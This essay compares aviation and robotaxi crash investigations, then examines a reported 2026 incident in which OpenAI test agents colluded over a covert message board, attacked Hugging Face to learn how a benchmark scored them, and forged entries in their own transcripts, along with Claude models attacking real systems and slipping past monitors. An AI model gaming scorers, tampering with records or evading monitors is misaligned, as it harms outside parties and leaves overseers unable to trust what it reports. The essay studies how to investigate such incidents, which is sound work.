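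The recorder sampled the angle too seldom to catch every spike, so its data alone could not prove this sequence, and investigators worked it out from Airbus's analysis of the algorithm. The recorder also held no data about events inside the faulty unit. The best clue to those events was that the false angles matched the numbers the unit would have sent if it had labelled the altitude as angle of attack. A search of maintenance data found the same failure on two other flights, one of them with the same unit, bringing the total to three known cases in more than 128 million hours of operation.

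Tests of the unit never reproduced the fault, and investigators did not find what triggered it, according to the final report, published in December 2011. Airbus rewrote the algorithm anyway. Auditors of driving software should find it encouraging that Airbus could make the aircraft safe against the bad data without knowing where it came from.

### Lion Air flight 610

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea about 12 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Divers recovered the flight data recorder within three days, but the voice recorder was not recovered from the mud until January.

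The data showed that the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one, and that the aircraft repeatedly moved its tail to push the nose down. The captain countered this more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, whose corrections were weaker. The recorder logged the nose-down movements as automatic trim. Investigators learned from Boeing that a function called MCAS had caused them, that it relied on one sensor at a time, and that the pilots' manuals did not describe it.

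The continuous recording still held the previous evening's flight, which gave investigators an unusually close comparison. The same aircraft had the same false reading on that flight, but the crew, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric trim and reached Jakarta.

The recorders could not show why the sensor was wrong. Indonesian investigators traced it through maintenance records to a repair shop in Florida. They tested similar equipment and found that a wrongly set switch could introduce a large offset during calibration. They could not confirm that mechanics had properly tested the sensor after installing it in Bali. An engineer supplied photographs as proof of the test, but investigators found that they showed a different aircraft.

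Identifying the mechanism early did not prevent a second crash. The American regulator sent pilots emergency instructions nine days after the first crash, and in November Indonesia's preliminary report described the sensor readings and the automatic trim, but the software stayed the same. In March 2019 MCAS again acted on a false sensor reading, and another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. Regulators grounded the fleet only after that crash. US prosecutors dealt with blame separately from the safety investigation, as intended under Annex 13. In 2021 Boeing admitted to them that two of its pilots had misled the American regulator about MCAS.

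### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors (GM). The Cruise car's left wheel ran over her, and the car stopped, then drove about 20 feet with her underneath.

The NTSB's list of automated-driving investigations does not include this crash. The main public account of the car's software is a redacted 86-page report by Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired. Koopman (2024) based his analysis of the crash on that report and a companion report by lawyers.

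Exponent found that the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked the Nissan and the pedestrian before the impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). It braked only slightly, a fraction of a second before it hit her, and then lost track of her. Most of her body was outside the lidar's view, as *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* explains. Her feet and lower legs stayed visible to a wide-angle camera on the left side until the car finally stopped. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them, according to Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024).

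The software also misclassified the collision, recording a side impact when the car had hit her with its front. The car would have stayed where it was after a frontal impact, but after a side impact it was supposed to clear the lane, which is reasonable if another car has scraped a door and nobody is in the way. The software's list of nearby objects included no people, so the car pulled over at 7.7 mph. Traveling 20 feet takes less than 2 seconds at that speed, and probably took under 4 if the car started from rest, so a remote assistant had almost no chance to intervene.

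The car would probably have stayed still if the software had correctly identified the type of impact or included a person on its object list. The software could also have treated the pedestrian's disappearance as a reason to wait, since it had been tracking her directly in front of the car until the moment of impact. In Tempe, the software also discarded information it had about a pedestrian a moment earlier. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision.

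### What Cruise told the regulators

The firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the lawyers' report, and Cruise (2024) filed it with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. The table combines the report with the facts in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California.

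| Disclosure | Did it include the dragging? |
|---|---|
| Video for journalists | No, it ended just before the car hit her |
| Call with NHTSA, 3 October | Not in words, and that part of the video failed to play |
| Written report to NHTSA, 3 October | No |
| Copy of the full video for NHTSA, 3 October | Yes |
| Meeting with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), 3 October | Disputed |
| Report to NHTSA after 10 days | No |
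| Report to NHTSA after 30 days | Yes |

Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had meant to disclose the dragging by playing the 45-second video and letting it "speak for itself". The company's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that their car had caused the first collision, and they volunteered information that helped them do so. A poor internet connection disrupted the video in three meetings. Quinn Emanuel could not establish which video the DMV had seen, even after a forensic search.

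The firm examined more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former staff and contractors, so its account of who knew what is probably sound. Its account of the company's intentions is weaker. The firm interviewed no regulators, and its clients were Cruise and GM. Writing for Stanford CIS, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's. In the later criminal settlement, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. That is hard to reconcile with a plan to rely on the video to show what happened, particularly since the company still had not corrected its written report a week later, which a bad connection could not explain.

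The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year's pedestrian* (2024), and required a plan for better reporting. The criminal settlement added a $500,000 fine and three years of obligations, and prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms in that time. The utilities commission fined it another $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. The fines total about $2.1 million, which is small for a company of that size, and losing its permits cost it far more. Cruise dismissed many of its leaders and cut 24% of its workforce, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business.

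In an Annex 13 investigation, the investigators would have had the car's recordings, so nobody would have had to argue about which clip played in which meeting.

### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 a Tesla Model S went through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. The car was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires an attentive driver. When the families sued Tesla, they faced the same difficulty an auditor would, because the company held the evidence.

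The Washington Post described the dispute in August 2025. Within minutes of the crash, the car had sent a package of data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. Tesla said for years that it did not have the data. The families' lawyers then hired a hacker, who found traces of the upload in a copy of the car's memory, and Tesla located the file on its own servers. The company called this a mistake and denied hiding anything. The data helped the families argue that the car had detected the SUV before hitting it. Tesla blamed the driver, who had his foot on the accelerator.

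Jurors found Tesla 33% responsible. They awarded $42.6 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages against it, and in February 2026 a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending and summarises the brief that business groups filed in July. The groups object to the size of the punitive damages and to a duty to adopt non-standard features. An appeal on those grounds may well end without any ruling on how Tesla handled the data.

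Electrek rightly argues that the verdict matters because a jury saw internal Tesla evidence. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents it would never publish, but it is a poor substitute for custody of the recorder. The families needed years, lawyers and a specialist who could read the car's memory. Most people hurt in a crash have none of these, and if the memory had been overwritten, the specialist would have found nothing.

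### The child in Santa Monica

The NTSB is now investigating two Waymo cases, one involving the school bus in Austin and the other a collision with a 9-year-old girl in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the facts of the Santa Monica collision established by March. At about 8:30 a.m., five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign near a school. The girl got out of the last one, went around its front and quickly crossed the road. An empty Waymo car coming the other way at 17 mph braked but hit her near its right headlight. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

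A surveillance camera at the school also filmed the street, so these facts don't come from Waymo alone. The NTSB has not published the speed at impact or when the software detected the girl. Waymo says the car struck her at under 6 mph and that its system "immediately detected" her (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School*, 2026). The board has not yet determined a probable cause.

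The most important open question may be whether 17 mph was a suitable speed. The limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone ended only about 40 feet earlier, a distance the car would cover in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. The car's log will show whether it was speeding inside the zone or kept to 15 mph there and sped up just afterwards.

At 15 mph instead of 17, the car would have stopped before reaching her if it had begun braking at the same spot and equally hard. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over the same distance. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph removes 17² − 6² = 253, more than the 15² = 225 needed to stop from 15 mph. This calculation assumes constant braking and relies on Waymo's figure for the impact speed. It doesn't show that the car broke a rule, but it does show why hitting her at a lower speed than a human driver would have is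 an incomplete defence.

NHTSA opened its own investigation five days after the crash. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) covers whether the car was cautious enough for the time and place, how the software is meant to behave around schools, and what it did after the impact. It says the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB says she crossed between two cars in a queue. The difference matters when judging the car's caution, since a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time is an obvious place to expect children.

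### What companies have to report

Waymo told NHTSA about the crash the same day. Waymo had to report it under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect in June 2025 and runs until April 2028. The order covers crashes on public roads in which an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that both steers and controls speed, was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

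| Crash | Driverless systems | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag, or a pedestrian or cyclist hit | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | 5 days | Not by itself |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Monthly | No |
| Lesser damage, if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Monthly | No |

The five-day reporting period starts when the company hears of the crash, even if it hasn't confirmed that the crash happened. A company that fails to report truthfully faces a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Cruise's $1.5 million penalty was about 1% of that maximum.

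A report is a short form with a written narrative. It doesn't include the sensor log, and the order doesn't require reports of near misses. Companies must pass on important new information if they receive it, but NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that they don't have to look for it. Companies also don't report how far their cars have driven, so the crash totals can't show which company has the safer fleet.

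Companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential the three entries an outside investigator would most want: the version of the automation, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. With all three blacked out, a reader can learn that a certain model of car hit a cyclist in a certain month, but little about why.

For most of a year, Tesla was the only operator of driverless cars to withhold every crash narrative. It has since released all 17, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*, and most of the crashes do not appear to have been the system's fault. But the narratives also showed that remote operators were driving in at least two of them, as Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes. Nobody could have worked that out from the other entries in the crash reports. Tesla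 still withholds nearly all narratives for its driver-assistance crashes, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none, by Electrek's count.

These rules are unlikely to tighten soon. When NHTSA sought to renew the programme, some commenters asked it to have someone verify the reports. NHTSA declined in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), because checking would delay the reports and it can investigate further when it needs to. It kept the order unchanged and plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. In June it also withdrew AV STEP, a proposed programme that would have offered participating companies possible exemptions from vehicle standards in exchange for mandatory reporting and public disclosure, according to Crowell's *NHTSA proposes updates to federal brake standards for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Consumer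 Reports had complained in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) that the amended order did little about underreporting.

### The companies' case for confidentiality

Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), a letter about data on eight crashes, makes the usual argument for keeping crash files confidential. It says competitors could use the files to learn how the software works, which data points the cars capture and how the company investigates its own incidents. There are other reasons for confidentiality. Camera footage shows strangers' faces and number plates. A first report, written within days, may be wrong, and lawyers will quote it for years. Engineers may also write less candidly if they expect their notes to be published.

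Some of this is persuasive, and aviation accepts a version of it. Annex 13 protects cockpit recordings and statements from the public and the courts for much the same reason, but investigators get everything. Raw logs and source code could reasonably stay confidential on the same terms. But it is hard to believe that a paragraph saying the car was reversing and hit a pole contains trade secrets, since four large carmakers publish such paragraphs almost without exception.

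### What can move from the air to the road

Custody of evidence should be the easiest practice to copy. After a serious crash, the operator would have to preserve the raw sensor data, the exact software version and any messages with remote assistants, and give an independent investigator a copy within a day or two. Under this rule, Cruise's regulators would have had the complete video, and the Benavides family would not have needed a hacker to recover the crash data.

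Reading the data is harder. An accident laboratory can read an airliner's flight recorder with its own equipment and a list of what each value means, but a robotaxi's log may be meaningless without the company's software. The Qantas investigators had a similar problem with the faulty unit and tested it with the manufacturer's help. Before getting a permit, robotaxi operators could deposit with the investigator a working playback tool and a copy of the driving software that can run on recorded data. The investigator could then repeat a company's analysis instead of watching the company do it. The party system would also work better if the group included someone who understands driving software and doesn't work for the operator, such as a university engineer or a rival's engineer under a confidentiality agreement.

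Aviation's timetable is too slow for robotaxi accidents. If a company updates its software every week, the version in the crash will be 50 to 100 versions old when the NTSB reports a year or two later. The report would still help other companies and help explain how the fault got past testing. But within days of the crash, someone has to run the crash data through the current version to find out whether the cars now on the road have the same fault. The company also has to keep the old version for comparison.

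Whole fleets of aircraft shared faults before robotaxis existed. The flaw in the Qantas aircraft's algorithm was not peculiar to that aircraft, and every 737 MAX had MCAS. Robotaxi fleets can change faster, since an update can spread a repair or a new fault to thousands of cars overnight. Shared software also helps investigators, who can search the whole fleet's logs for the same sequence of events. After the Cruise crash, the natural search was for every other collision that the software had labelled a side impact, to see how often the label was wrong. The regulator must keep the power to stop a fleet during an investigation, and the Ethiopian crash shows why it should settle beforehand what evidence would trigger a stop.

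Aviation's practice of separating cause from blame only partly applies to robotaxis. Remote assistants and engineers deserve the same protection as pilots when they describe their own mistakes. That protection shouldn't cover false reports, and it doesn't in aviation, where prosecutors charged Boeing with deceiving its regulator. If Cruise hadn't been prosecuted for its false crash report, the next company would have had less reason to report honestly.

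There are also too many crashes for the NTSB to investigate them all. NHTSA expects about 2,800 five-day reports a year on driverless systems. Even if the NTSB finished ten investigations a year, it would cover fewer than one report in 250. It should choose the crashes investigators can learn the most from, including some in which nobody was badly hurt. For the rest, NHTSA could require a standard package containing about 30 seconds of sensor data, the object list, the car's plan and the software version, and have its own staff re-run a random sample.

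## Investigating an incident among AI agents

AI agents have no equivalent of Annex 13, the international standard for investigating aircraft accidents. When a group of agents causes harm, outside investigators see only what the company that ran the agents agrees to show.

The fullest public example is from July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can break into software. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had been given impossible tasks, and they attacked mainly to find out how ExploitGym would score them. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research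 model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation and published it on 26 August.

### How people noticed

OpenAI published its own technical report the same day. It describes several occasions on which people saw part of what was going on.

| Date | What people saw | What they did |
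|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board | No response reported |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agent activity caused an outage, and responders found that someone had taken over an internal service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
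| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer |
| 19–20 July | A security tool raised another alert | Stopped the test, found the link and told Hugging Face |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after the June alert. The alerts came from ordinary security tools, not collusion detectors. No agent told a person, though METR's search found three to six that considered it.

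Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats the June alert as a missed warning, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, although other staff had known about it since May.

OpenAI also says that its present monitoring, which reads agents' reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The engineers made this estimate knowing what to look for, as in Uber's re-run of the Tempe crash. The estimate also doesn't cover what the team would have done after being paged. When an alert reached people on 27 June, they let the test continue. OpenAI now also requires staff to pause the activity after the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30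 minutes that the alert is false, and this change may matter more than the monitoring.

### Six days on OpenAI's premises

The investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and planned one two-day visit. OpenAI invited them back twice in August to fill gaps they had pointed out, for six days in all. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free credit for OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

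The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The investigators could not examine the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the breach, or OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by the Redwood member of the team.

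The investigators therefore could not examine the decision of 27 June, though it is probably the one other companies could learn most from. At Überlingen, investigators examined the control room's staffing and telephones as well as the aircraft. Here, the public has only OpenAI's account. The agreed period formally began on 26 June, but the investigators saw just one transcript from before 6 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, which fairly describes the data.

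OpenAI was allowed to remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the terms. METR was free to say whether the removals mattered, and it says that none did except those noted in the text. Among other things, OpenAI removed details of how it had trained the main model and limited direct quotations of agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in METR's private report to the company.

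METR also admits that its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction were affected by knowing that its work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. Readers can't see this influence from the redactions. METR stands by its conclusions, and the admission is to its credit, but an investigator with a legal right of entry would not have to weigh what it publishes against future access.

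The most serious restriction was that nobody could run the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that even its own researchers could not use it. This was a sensible precaution after the model had attacked another company, but it ruled out re-running an agent with one thing changed.

Anthropic could do such tests after Claude models broke into real systems during its own cybersecurity evaluations. The models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, so in July 2026 Anthropic said they appeared to have believed this. It later re-ran one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, from points within the incident, with stronger evidence that the systems were real. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks it was too ready to accept what the models wrote. METR's account of why OpenAI's agents joined the attack also relies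 mostly on the agents' written reasoning, and it has not been tested this way.

### Which transcripts to read

The investigators relied mainly on a copy of 1.2 million entries from the message board, many of them fragments of larger files, and on about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI chose the transcripts, and how it chose them determined what the inquiry could find.

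For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a sample can show how the attackers worked, but not what share of agents joined the attack or how the rest differed from those that did. Suppose 1,000 agents saw the message board. The search would return mostly transcripts from agents that joined, so the sample would look much the same whether 100 or 600 had done so. It can also miss steps that nobody thought to search for.

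For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had come into contact with the message board, some of which were already in the first set. These transcripts let the investigators count the agents that had the opportunity to join the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. The investigators also learned on this visit that agents had altered some of their records, though the extra time may have helped them discover this as much as the extra data did.

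The later sample has its own selection problem. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and most never used the board, so the sample can't show what distinguished the agents that did. OpenAI, which had all the runs, found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, which is good evidence that impossible tasks led agents to use it.

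The investigators checked whether the samples were complete by picking random messages and looking for the agent that wrote each one. In the first sample, they found the writers of only 3 of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI searched again and found 6, then traced a quarter of about 300 messages. Allowing for missed matches, the first sample held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

In the final set, the investigators located the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and identified a likely author for six more. METR concludes that the set contains a little over 90% of the activity on the board. With 100 messages, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way. The check covers only the main board. METR believes the agents' other channels carried a small minority of the traffic, but it did not investigate them as carefully.

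### Putting times on single actions

The transcripts had approximate start and end times, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not recover them within the time and computing available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date. They estimated the times in between by counting steps:

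t = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (k − k₁) / (k₂ − k₁)

where k is the step in question, and k₁ and k₂ are the nearest steps with known times t₁ and t₂. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 100 and 10:20 at step 140, step 110 gets the time 10:05. The formula treats all steps as equally long. If one of the first ten had taken 15 minutes, the true time would have been about 10:16.

The investigators tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from neighbouring ones. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the tests mostly covered periods where times were easy to estimate.

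As an independent check, they then asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. An agent had seen the time for ten of them, and those times were right to within seconds. The other ten times were estimates, which were right to within a few minutes. The check is useful, but the sample is small. A method that made a large error one time in five would still get ten out of ten about 11% of the time.

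Estimates like these are accurate enough to show that activity surged on the afternoon of 11 July, but less reliable for deciding which agent did something first. At least three agents seem to have got a technique working before the agent whose version spread, though METR acknowledges that its times may be wrong.

### Records that agents had altered

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained false entries that agents had produced on purpose. All were small tests and easy to spot. METR looked for subtler changes and found none, but it can't rule them out, since a good enough forgery would be undetectable. A tamper-evident log would not have been enough, because it preserves an entry that was false when written. An auditor needs a second record from a machine the agents can't reach.

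OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. METR found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both statements can be true if those transcripts differ from the logs OpenAI was referring to, or if OpenAI meant only changes to existing entries. An auditor would want to settle this, because monitors that read false entries may miss what the agents did.

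The copy of the message board has a similar weakness, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents deleted anything important, because the attempts it saw failed and they had little reason to. But METR had no transcripts from 19 July to check.

### Using AI to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If they averaged 2 million, they contained about 2 billion words in total, which would take one person around 65 years to read full-time. AI could read them all once in about seven minutes at the highest rate OpenAI allowed. The investigators had little choice but to delegate most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the same model had taken part in the attack.

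They used it to run twelve searches across the whole set, each for one kind of behaviour, and then read selected passages themselves. The search for altered records missed a case they already knew about, in the transcript of the agent that had started the message board, so the figure of 96 is a minimum. About half of the ten hits in the search for agents that considered alerting a person were false. Earlier searches with looser definitions had put the share of agents interested in altering their transcripts at about 50%, while a strict search for clear interest put it at 20%.

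Other errors were harder to catch. One AI analyst left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR also found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an AI analyst described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the case, the second suggested that the first had been too harsh. METR saw no sign that the model was lying to protect other agents, but doubts that it would have noticed such lying.

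Anthropic ran into both problems. Its first AI-run search for incidents missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff found them only while assembling data for METR. Anthropic also tested new monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, and they missed it because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the systems were simulated.

Anthropic began its second search with a simple scan of 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. This is a better design, because a person can check exactly what a simple scan will and won't catch. The second stage still depends on a model's judgement, and ideally that model would come from another developer.

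Investigators can also estimate how many cases an AI search misses. Suppose they read a random sample of transcripts themselves and find 20 that agents had altered, 15 of which the AI search had flagged. The search then catches about 75% of cases, so 96 hits would suggest a true total of about 128. With only 20 known cases, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 105 to 190, but that range is still more informative than "at least 96". The known cases have to come from random reading, because cases that investigators stumble on tend to be the obvious ones.

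### Compared with an accident investigation

| | Airline accident | OpenAI inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The country where it happened | The company, by invitation |
| Who controls the evidence | The lead investigator | OpenAI, which selected and copied it |
| Who sets the questions | The investigators | The investigators and OpenAI together |
| Tests on the machine | Usually possible, with the manufacturer's help | Not on the main model |
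| Who controls the published text | The investigators | METR, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
| Time allowed | 30 days for a preliminary report, 12 months for a final one if possible | 28 days from agreement to publication |
| Fixes | Recommendations, with 90 days to reply | Outside the scope |

The timing suggests that the inquiry should be compared with a preliminary report, which sets out facts and leaves the cause for later. By that standard it was very good. The investigators were on the premises nine days after OpenAI made the connection, obtained agents' unedited reasoning, and published the error rates of their own methods. OpenAI also deserves credit for supplying better data as the inquiry went on, though not every time the investigators asked. When they proposed a broader set on 3 August, OpenAI chose to carry on with the existing data because rebuilding the rest would take much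 longer, and they received the nearly complete set only with the third visit. No one has a duty to write the final report, which would also cover staff and safeguards.

Anthropic has since agreed to wider terms for METR's inquiry into its four incidents, though it did so voluntarily. METR has eight weeks, which both sides can extend, and has access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information.

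### What developers should keep and disclose

Before the incident, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) had recommended logging agents' inputs and outputs, and noted that the providers of the tools agents use could keep logs too. Combining the two sets of logs would help investigators reconstruct what several agents did together, and would give them a source outside the developer's control.

The most detailed proposal, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), separates what a company should put in every incident report from what it should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

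| | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Logs with sensitive parts removed | Complete inputs, outputs and reasoning, with times |
| System | Exact version, and settings such as random seeds | Training details, a history of changes, and access to the same version |
| Tools | What each tool was and what it allowed | What the agent did with it, how it got access, and any errors |

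They sort causes into three groups, and the OpenAI incident has examples of each. *System factors* come from how developers built the agent. For example, OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. *Contextual factors* come from the situation, such as the impossible tasks. *Cognitive errors* are mistakes in how an agent handles information. OpenAI's agents wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts, so they tried to alter the transcripts. None of the three groups clearly covers the staff who let the test continue, so an investigator should add a fourth for the people in charge.

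Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that keeping all this costs money. Storing text costs little. At 4 bytes a token, a transcript of 5 million tokens takes 20 MB, and 1,300 of them take 26 GB, about as much as 21 minutes of the lidar data in the earlier example. Recording the time of each action would add 8 bytes per action and would have saved the investigators much of their trouble. Keeping an old model and its test environment working costs more, so it makes sense to require that only after a serious incident.

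Deciding how long to keep the data is harder. Ezell and colleagues suggest a standard period that a company extends if someone opens an investigation, and longer periods for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend money. They cite Anthropic's 30-day default for customers' data as a similar practice. Thirty days would have been too short here, since records from late May would have been deleted before the attack in July. Anthropic didn't find its fourth incident, which happened in January, until August, so even the EU AI Act's six-month minimum might not have been enough.

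Privacy is a weak objection to keeping records of internal tests, which involve no customers, although OpenAI's transcripts may well include data that agents took from other people. The objection is much stronger when agents handle someone's email or medical records. Some business customers also have contracts under which the developer stores nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, and suggest limiting who can get such contracts. A developer could also keep the times, model version and tool names without the content, which would at least show that many agents had contacted the same service at once.

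Companies also worry that records could expose them to liability, as carmakers do with crash recorders. Ezell and colleagues say unclear law discourages companies from keeping good records. A legal duty to keep them would remove the advantage of keeping none.

Trade secrets are the most difficult objection. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned the pace of research and not an incident, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the removals as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That reason may be good, but readers can't check it. METR was at least allowed to disclose that the removals affected its main evidence, and every agreement of this kind should include that right. For serious incidents, a public body should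 also receive the complete report and decide which removals are justified.
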